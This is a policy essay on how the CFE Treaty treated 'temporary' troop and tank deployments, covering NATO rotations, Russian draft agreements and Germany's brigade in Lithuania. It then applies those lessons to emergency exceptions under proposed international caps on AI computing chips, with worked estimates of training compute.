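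The NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016) summarises William Alberque's study of what the 1997 pledge meant to those who made it. Although Russia accused NATO of breaking the pledge, Alberque concluded that none of the measures announced in Wales or Warsaw came near its thresholds.

Dyner and colleagues also defend the deployments, but they apply two different standards. They measure the four battlegroups, about 4,000 soldiers, against Russia's strict 2009 definition, which allows one brigade in all the new members together, and find them below the limit. For the American armoured brigade, they switch to the more generous definition of the 1990s and count soldiers country by country. Under the 2009 definition, the battlegroups and the armoured brigade together would clearly have exceeded the limit. This doesn't prove that NATO broke the pledge, since it had never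 accepted the 2009 definition, but the deployments were modest only by the older standard.

They also argue that the allies could even have made the presence permanent, because the pledge applied to the "current and foreseeable security environment" of 1997 and Russia had since changed that environment by force. They point out that Russia had promised similar restraint but had formed three new divisions in its west by 2016.

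For an inspector counting tanks, the rotating presence was not temporary. If 87 American tanks leave Poland and 87 others arrive, Poland still has 87 American tanks. Sometimes the tanks themselves stayed. According to *Challenges to NATO's security*, the United States announced in June 2015 that it would place about 250 armoured vehicles in Central and Eastern Europe, enough for a heavy brigade of up to 5,000 soldiers. Crews could then fly in and out while the vehicles remained in place.

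Rotating units would have made no difference under the adapted agreement either, because its limits applied to weapons, not units. In 1997 the United States defined a temporary deployment as lasting a few months at most. A nine-month stay already stretches that definition, and a presence of almost ten years does not fit it. The United States did not break its word, however, because the definition covered forces above a treaty limit, and these forces were almost certainly below one.

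Rotation still made a practical difference because it is easy to stop. While Russia needed almost eight years after Istanbul to leave two bases in Georgia, the United States sent a brigade home from Romania in October 2025 and didn't replace it. Romania said that about 1,000 American soldiers would remain. Poland and the Baltic states kept asking for permanent bases because they knew how easily a rotation could end.

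### One armoured brigade and the allowance

The American brigade that arrived in January 2017 had 87 Abrams tanks, 144 Bradley infantry fighting vehicles and 18 self-propelled howitzers, according to figures that the US Army published at the time. The table sets them beside the limits that governments had agreed or proposed:

| | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic temporary deployment (1999) | 153 | 241 | 140 | No limit |
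| Lavrov's draft (2009) | 41 | 188 | 90 | 42 days a year |
| American armoured brigade (2017) | 87 | 144 | 18 | About nine months |

The brigade would have used 57 percent of the basic allowance for tanks, 60 percent for ACVs and 13 percent for artillery. These shares are slightly too low because they leave out the brigade's heavy mortars, which the treaty counted as artillery, and some armoured carriers other than the Bradleys. The full totals would very probably still have been within the allowance.

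A host with no free room under its ceilings could therefore have hosted one such brigade as a basic temporary deployment, without an emergency conference. A second brigade would have brought the total to 174 tanks and 288 ACVs, both above the basic limit. Poland could have treated this as an exceptional deployment, but Romania and Bulgaria could not, because they belonged to the old flank.

The 2009 Russian draft would have ruled out even the first American armoured brigade, both because it was a brigade and because it had more than twice the permitted number of tanks, though it had fewer ACVs and far fewer guns than the draft allowed. The draft's limits fit an infantry force with a single tank battalion, whereas an American armoured brigade is built around its tanks. The brigade would therefore have exceeded the tank limit even if the United States had called it something smaller.

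### Ceilings that nobody was near

The allowance for temporary deployments was probably never needed in these countries. In January 2007, NATO's CFE members held 61,281 treaty-limited weapons, some 40,000 fewer than the original treaty allowed. The adapted agreement would have lowered their combined national limits to 92,678, according to a note in the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*. That would still have left room for 31,397 more weapons, and an armoured brigade with about 250 would have used less than one percent of that room.

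Individual host countries in Central Europe also had room for deployments under their ceilings. Lachowski found in 2007 that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had reduced their weapons to well below those limits. Poland could have admitted the American brigade's 87 tanks under its ceiling of 1,730 if its own army had no more than 1,643. Under the lower ceiling of 1,577 that Poland had promised, its army could have had up to 1,490.

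The trend continued after 2007. In January 2010 the treaty's thirty members together reported 20,979 tanks against a limit of 40,000, according to figures Lachowski reproduces, though Russia's data were incomplete by then.

The one piece of contrary evidence is the Arms Control Association's statement that suspending the treaty in 2023 gave NATO more flexibility to deploy forces on its northern and southern flanks, including in Romania and Bulgaria. But this refers to the original treaty, whose flank limits still applied to whole groups of states, so it doesn't show that any particular country had reached a ceiling.

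Three of the four battlegroups went to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had no CFE ceilings and did not have to submit CFE reports. Russia had no right under the treaty to inspect the foreign tanks there. Russia had complained in 2004 that the Baltic states were a "legal black hole", and NATO had responded by pledging not to deploy substantial numbers of treaty-limited weapons in its new member states.

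A definition of "temporary" would have mattered most for the NATO battlegroups in the Baltic states. The Baltic armies had almost no tanks in 2017. If the three countries had joined the adapted agreement with ceilings close to what they owned, as Russia would presumably have wanted, nearly every tank in the battlegroups would have needed the temporary allowance. NATO would then have had to explain to the Joint Consultative Group every two months why a presence it described as continuous was also temporary. Russia gave up the chance to demand that explanation when it suspended the treaty, although NATO's refusal to ratify the adapted agreement had already kept the Baltic states out.

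The spare room under the ceilings may not last. Ruiz Palmer and Simon (2026) describe the current European military build-up as the most significant in decades, and Poland is buying hundreds of American and South Korean tanks. If governments ever revived the ceilings at their 1999 levels, the allowances for temporary deployments above them could matter in Poland for the first time.

### The Russian draft of December 2021

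With its troops massed around Ukraine, Russia published a draft agreement with NATO on 17 December 2021. Under the draft, Russia and the countries that belonged to NATO on 27 May 1997 would not deploy any forces or weapons in other European states beyond those already there on that date. The draft was based on Lavrov's Article 4 of 2009 but dropped its definitions, with no threshold of 41 tanks or 42 days, and omitted the words "permanent" and "substantial".

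Read literally, the 2021 text would have required NATO to withdraw all four battlegroups and the American armoured brigade. It would not have allowed even a single company to stay, whereas the 2009 draft would have let an allied battalion with 40 tanks remain in Latvia indefinitely.

Russia's draft kept the exception for emergencies, but it required all the parties to consent to a deployment, even one meant to remove a threat to the security of one or more of them. The adapted agreement had left the decision to the host and sending states. NATO had thirty members then, so 31 governments, including Russia's, would have had a veto. The exception would therefore have been useless against Russia, the country that NATO's eastern members feared.

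The allies rejected the demand and urged Russia to return to observing the CFE Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. But in a written reply leaked to the Spanish newspaper El País, the United States offered to discuss a narrower limit. It and Russia could both promise not to put offensive ground-launched missiles or "permanent forces with a combat mission" in Ukraine, though the United States didn't define "permanent" here either.

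Russia may have meant its draft as an opening bid, or as a demand that NATO was certain to refuse. Its invasion of Ukraine two months later suggests the second is more likely.

### From battlegroups to a permanent brigade

After the invasion of February 2022, NATO set up four more battlegroups, in Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. At the Madrid summit that June the allies agreed to enlarge the battlegroups to brigades "where and when required".

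The United States announced at the same summit that its V Corps forward headquarters in Poland would be permanent. NATO's 1998 statement on restraint had exempted headquarters and support units, so this was a smaller change than it seemed. American combat brigades continued to rotate.

Germany broke with the formula in 2023, when it promised Lithuania a permanent brigade. It formally set up the 45th Panzer Brigade in April 2025 and plans to have about 4,800 soldiers and 200 civilian staff there by the end of 2027. Soldiers are to move to Lithuania for years and may bring their families. Germany does not describe the brigade as temporary, and it is hard to argue that a tank brigade isn't a substantial combat force.

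Germany's change is striking because it had been among the allies most attached to restraint. In 1998 it tried to limit exceptional deployments, and twenty years later Dyner and colleagues still listed it among the governments that wanted broader dialogue with Russia. Germany has a simple defence, since the pledge was tied to the security environment of 1997, which is gone. The brigade might also fit the Russian definition of the late 1990s, which allowed one brigade in each new member.

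Ruiz Palmer and Simon wrote in May 2026 that the United States was turning its attention to the Western Hemisphere and the Indo-Pacific and expected Europe to take the main responsibility for its conventional defence. The American withdrawal from Romania fits that description.

Congress has tried to slow the reductions. A defence law of December 2025 restricts the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days unless it first certifies to Congress that the cut serves American interests. The law counts stationed and rotating troops together. It also sets a limit in days on temporary changes, which the CFE negotiators never managed to do, but its limit applies to troop reductions rather than deployments.

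### Proposals to define "temporary"

Experts had been proposing changes to the adapted agreement since before the rotations began. Lachowski summarises the 2009 debate, in which several experts wanted to define "substantial combat forces" by numbers and area, and perhaps to write the definition into the treaty. Some proposed zones with fewer weapons along the borders of states in dispute. Others wanted to divide Russia's flank limit into smaller ceilings for individual Russian provinces and nearby regions of neighbouring countries.

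They also wanted to make it harder for states to use all the treaty's flexibility at once. The German analyst Wolfgang Richter recalled a worry from the 1990s that new members and small countries could together gather several army corps. A regional limit on all foreign heavy weapons would address this better than separate limits for each host. It would also matter much less whether a deployment was "temporary", because tanks would count from their first day, whether they belonged to one brigade or to several in succession.

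A limit based on days or unit size is easier to evade, and governments already have practice. The Vienna Document, a separate set of rules on military transparency, requires a state to invite observers to exercises above a certain size. In September 2009 Belarus reported an exercise, Zapad, just below every threshold, while Russia held another, Ladoga, nearby. Lachowski gives these figures:

| | Troops | Tanks | ACVs |
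|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for observers | 13,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Zapad-2009 | 12,500 | 228 | 470 |
| Ladoga-2009 | 7,400 | 150 | 100 |
| Both exercises | 19,900 | 378 | 570 |

Together the two exercises exceeded every threshold. Russia declared 12,700 troops for Zapad 2017, and Dyner and colleagues put the total at 60,000 to 70,000, including connected manoeuvres. A government that splits its exercises this way could also split a brigade into battalions, or send it home on the forty-second day and bring it back in January. A workable rule would have to add up the weapons of all foreign units in a region over any twelve months and provide for inspectors whom the host cannot turn away.

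The distinction between permanent and temporary stationing has come up again in the talks on ending the war in Ukraine. A 28-point American draft leaked in November 2025 would have had NATO agree not to station troops in Ukraine. European governments proposed different wording, published by Reuters, under which NATO would not "permanently" station troops "under its command" there in peacetime. That wording would have allowed a rotating force, a national force outside NATO's command or any force in wartime, and it didn't specify how long a unit could stay before its presence became permanent.

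In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent with Ukraine to send troops there after a ceasefire. Russia has rejected any force from NATO countries in Ukraine, whatever its size or length of stay, and has said it would treat such troops as legitimate targets.

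## Emergency exceptions to limits on AI computing clusters

Some researchers want governments to limit the hardware used for artificial intelligence, much as the CFE Treaty limited tanks. Companies train the largest AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. These clusters are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. If an agreement capped the chips in each country, some government would eventually ask to exceed its cap in an emergency. Negotiators would have to decide how much extra hardware to allow, for how long, and who could end the exception.

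### Emergencies in the existing proposals

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning any training run of more than 10^24 operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft sets no national ceilings on chips, so it has no clause for exceeding them. Three of its provisions come close:

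- The head of the agreement's technical body could change the training limits, or the size of cluster that needs monitoring, at once if waiting "poses a security risk". The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.
- The technical body could allow training above the limit for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, unless a council member vetoed it.
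- Moving chips would normally require 14 days' notice and advance approval. In an emergency the parties could move them first and report it "as soon as practicable".

The first provision changes the rule for everyone and was probably meant for tightening limits quickly. The second depends on what the training is for and has no time limit. The third lets chips move without giving any country more of them.

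The closest thing to a territorial ceiling on chips was the AI Diffusion rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 to limit exports of advanced chips. Close allies were exempt, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, each of the remaining countries was allocated 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027. That was enough for about 50,000 H100 chips, which count as 15,824 units each. Exporters could expect a refusal beyond that limit.

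A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its chip allocation, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* records. The extra chips could stay, and a country got them for its diplomatic alignment rather than because of a crisis, so the increase only slightly resembles a second tier. The exceptions that BIS announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) covered allies, supply chains and small orders, but not emergencies. The Commerce Department announced on 12 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before exporters had to comply with most of it.

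*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power used for training and recommends that it last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Before then, a country could leave because of extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke chose that period in case a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the members could leave in time to stay ahead.

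Finke's proposal does not let a country exceed the limit temporarily. A frightened government would have to comply or leave, which is a good argument for some kind of temporary exception. Under the MIRI draft, leaving would not help in an emergency, because withdrawal requires 12 months' notice and the country would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

Older proposals don't include such an exception either. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) includes emergency plans, but these are for halting dangerous AI quickly. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), proposals set a threshold for training computation and regulate AI that exceeds it. Such a threshold applies to each training run separately, whereas a territorial ceiling applies to the total in a country, which probably explains why nobody has drafted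 a clause letting a country temporarily exceed its limit.

Scher and colleagues cite many arms control treaties as precedents, and Finke surveys agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, but neither mentions the CFE Treaty. Finabel's *The crisis of conventional arms control in Europe and emerging technologies* (2021) covers both the CFE Treaty and AI, but treats AI as a new military technology that arms control has to catch up with. The comparison below is therefore new, and none of these authors has endorsed it.

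### Applying the 1999 choices to chips

An agreement that capped the chips on each country's territory, whoever owned them, could allow countries to exceed their ceilings temporarily. Negotiators would first have to choose between a fixed allowance and one proportional to each country's ceiling. The Adapted CFE Agreement used a fixed allowance, based roughly on the size of a brigade. A fixed allowance of 100,000 chips would let any country that could buy and power them train a large model, even if its ordinary ceiling was tiny.

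A proportional allowance has the opposite fault. If it were 10 percent, a country with a ceiling of 20,000 chips could add 2,000, while one with a ceiling of 5 million could add 500,000, ten times the standard allocation under the Diffusion rule. A fixed amount is better, provided the negotiators base it on how much computation a dangerous training run needs. The Diffusion rule gave countries flat allocations, but its broadest authorisation for companies from the United States and close allies set percentage limits. A company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in those countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country.

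The 1999 negotiators kept the larger temporary deployments out of the flank because extra tanks there were more dangerous to the neighbours. A computing cluster is about as useful to its owner in Portugal as in Poland, so geography is a poor test of eligibility. It would make more sense to limit exceptions to countries where inspectors already had access to the site and could measure what the chips were doing.

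Host consent mattered in Georgia and Moldova because the foreign equipment came with foreign soldiers. Governments usually want data centres, so a host's consent would rarely be in doubt and wouldn't reassure anyone else. It matters more which governments are responsible for the cluster. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and they would hold all three states responsible. An exception could similarly require the host, the owner's government and the user's government each to submit a notice, so that other members could compare the notices.

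The adapted agreement's two tiers differed mainly in size, and the larger one depended on "exceptional circumstances" that nobody defined. AI negotiators would face the same problem. Finke rates extraordinary events low on verifiability as a reason for relaxing a limit, and points out that states still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The two tiers would be easier to police if they had different purposes:

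- A basic exception could replace lost capacity. If a flood destroyed a data centre in one country, a neighbour could host the same number of chips until the owner rebuilt it. The chips would still count towards the owner's total.
- An exceptional one could add capacity, and would need the other members' approval first.

The next choice is how long an exception can last. The 1999 rule reclassified an exercise as a deployment after 42 days, but set no end date for the deployment. The 30-day rule in the MIRI draft is better because the change lapses unless the council acts. An AI exception should end the same way, and the first notice should state its end date. Georgia's long dispute with Russia over two bases shows the risk of settling the date later.

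Inspections would have to start much sooner than under the CFE schedule. The MIRI draft provides for continuous on-site monitoring. For an exception, inspectors should be on site before anyone switches on the extra chips.

A conference that could only hear explanations would be even weaker for computing clusters than it was for tanks. Giving it the power to end an exception might not help, depending on the voting rule. If ending an exception required consensus, the country using it could block the decision. If continuing one required consensus, any rival could end it, including the rival that caused the emergency. A workable compromise would be to allow a short exception without approval and require approval to extend it. The MIRI draft has this structure for changes to its limits, but only council members have a veto, so a country such as Japan or Britain would depend on the United States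 and China for anything beyond 30 days.

### What remains when the chips have gone

When Russia withdrew its excess weapons from the North Caucasus, it roughly restored the earlier military situation. Removing excess chips wouldn't undo AI training in the same way, because a trained model is a file that can be copied any number of times and runs on far fewer chips than it took to train. If a country trained a dangerous model during a 42-day exception and then removed every extra chip, it would be back under its ceiling and would still have the model.

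Members could demand that the host delete the model or hand it to an international body, but nobody could be sure that no second copy existed. Scher and colleagues accept a similar limit in their own plan. They consider it infeasible to stop people using models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are already public, so they only try to prevent large modifications. The extra hardware allowed under a temporary exception for training can therefore be removed when the exception ends, but the trained model could remain in use.

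Computing clusters also differ from tanks in that they can be used from another country. An engineer in Latvia can use a cluster in Poland over the internet. A territorial ceiling determines which government can inspect the chips, seize them or cut off their power, and these are good reasons to have one, but it has much less effect on who benefits from them. A country at its ceiling could rent computing time abroad, and would need to exceed the ceiling only if it distrusted the foreign host or had data that couldn't leave the country. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop countries outside the agreement from renting chips, if necessary.

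Chips are also harder to send back than brigades. A visiting brigade has a home base and a government that wants it back. Chips bought for an emergency may never have been installed anywhere else, and their owner has paid for a building, a power connection and cooling to use them. A chip's useful life is only a few years, so every month in a warehouse is expensive. An owner told to remove 100,000 chips after six weeks would have a strong incentive to lobby for an extension.

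If even the fastest data centre takes around four months to build, a country without an empty one could not finish building one within the 42 days allowed. The exception would help only countries that had built spare capacity in advance, which their rivals would reasonably see as preparation for breaking the limit.

One solution is to base the exception on chips already in the country, switched off and under seal. Under the MIRI draft, owners may have to power down chips while inspectors check that they stay off. In an emergency, the inspectors could remove the seals, and ending the exception would take hours because nobody would have to ship anything. The ceiling would then apply to active chips, much as the original CFE Treaty set separate limits for tanks in active units and tanks in storage. However, a government could also break the seals without permission and run the whole stock the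 same day.

### Forty-two days with 100,000 chips

Take a country that uses an exception to run 100,000 extra chips for 42 days, the CFE threshold for exercises. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Large training runs don't keep chips fully busy, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this. Forty-two days is 3,628,800 seconds, which gives:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,628,800 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations

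Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The exception would allow about seven times as much computation. Computing under the exception would exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about seven hours and pass 10^26 operations on day 29. The Diffusion rule controlled exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

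The table shows how much training the cluster could have done by the main deadlines of the 1999 rules.

| Days elapsed | Step under the 1999 rules | Operations so far | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Last day for the emergency conference to open | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 times |
| 21 | Explanatory report due | 7.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 times |
| 27 | First inspection of an exceptional deployment | 9.3 × 10^25 | 4.7 times |
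| 42 | An exercise becomes a deployment | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7.3 times |

The country could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 before the diplomats met. The treaty's deadlines were reasonable for tanks because 459 tanks are about as dangerous on day 27 as on day 2, but a cluster's total output grows every hour it runs.

The exception should therefore cap total computation as well as chips and days. The other two limits do imply a maximum, but a very high one, about 3.6 × 10^26 operations if the chips ran at full speed. A separate cap would let the negotiators allow a lot of hardware, which a government may need quickly, without also allowing very large training runs. With a cap of 2 × 10^25 operations, the 100,000 chips could run for just under six days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the 42-day limit before it reached the cap.

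The negotiators would have to agree on how to count operations. Chips perform more operations a second at lower numerical precision, and Scher and colleagues assume about 10^15 useful operations per second from an H100 at lower precision, two and a half times the rate in this example. On their assumption the same cluster would also reach 3.6 × 10^26 operations. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A cap that was safe when the treaty was signed would then be nine times too high two years later, so it would have to fall over time. Until chips have built-in tamper-resistant meters, which Scher and colleagues expect to take two to five years, inspectors would have to estimate the total from power use, declared workloads and reruns of samples.

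Another weakness of a cap on total computation is that it treats training a new model and running an existing one alike. A hospital system or a cyber defence agency might need a great deal of computation in an emergency without training anything. The simplest design would raise the ceiling on chips and keep the ordinary training limit in force. The extra chips could then run existing models at any scale, and most of the problem of the leftover model would disappear. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, which would make it somewhat easier for inspectors to tell the two apart. The separation isn't perfect, because running models can also have lasting results, for example if a government uses the extra chips to have AI systems do AI research.

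Some governments would object that they would need to train AI models if a country outside the agreement were about to overtake them. Finke treats that situation as a reason to leave the agreement. This seems right, because an exception large enough to win such a race would leave little of the limit for others to follow.

### Renewals, labels and several countries at once

The American brigades in Poland show how a series of short stays can last for years. The same could happen with chips if a government closed one exception on day 42 and opened another on day 43. Unlike successive brigades, which only prolong a presence, successive training periods add up, because developers routinely save an unfinished model and continue training it later. Three exceptions in a row could produce a single model trained with about 4.4 × 10^26 operations. The cap should therefore cover all of a country's exceptions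 in any 12-month period, including further training of a model begun under an earlier exception. Counting by calendar year would allow two full exceptions back to back around New Year, the same loophole as in Lavrov's 2009 draft.

Relabelling would be harder to prevent. CFE members could choose whether to call a movement an exercise or a deployment, and the Diffusion rule offered a similar choice. In the example on BIS's page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company's chips count against the host country's allocation until the company obtains a special authorisation. They then count against the company's own allocation instead, even though the data centre may be in the same place. The rule's exception for small orders also applied per customer. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (Mince, 2025) reports that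 each customer could receive 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s. At that limit, 59 customers in one country could have bought 100,000 H100s.

Under the MIRI draft, a government could call a large training run a safety evaluation, which is a permitted purpose. It could also declare the site sensitive for national security, which may entitle it to limit foreign inspectors' physical access. A territorial ceiling should therefore count the computing power of every chip in the country, regardless of its owner or declared purpose. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would resist this, as they did with tanks, and the CFE Treaty's exemption for the vehicles of internal security forces suggests that they might partly succeed.

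The Duma's 2004 complaint applies best to AI when several countries use the exception at once. If four countries each used the exception in the example, together they could perform 5.8 × 10^26 operations in 42 days. One developer could rent all four clusters and use them for different parts of the same project. The MIRI draft would restrict research into training methods that work across scattered sites, but a developer wouldn't need such methods to run separate experiments in each country. The cap on computation would have to apply to the developer as well as the host country.

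The members could also limit how many exceptions are open at once worldwide. The first country to claim an emergency might then use up the allowance, and a second country with a stronger case would have to wait.

If the United States claimed an exception because of a threat, China would probably claim one too, since it couldn't be sure what the American chips were doing. In a council where each has a veto, the easiest bargain would be to approve each other's requests, and the exceptions would turn into the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Barring the two from holding exceptions at the same time would rule out that bargain, but it would also mean refusing the second country even if its emergency were real. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence policy, the analogy between arms control and AI is "methodological, not strategic", and verification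 can't create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. A well-drafted exception can't create that interest either.
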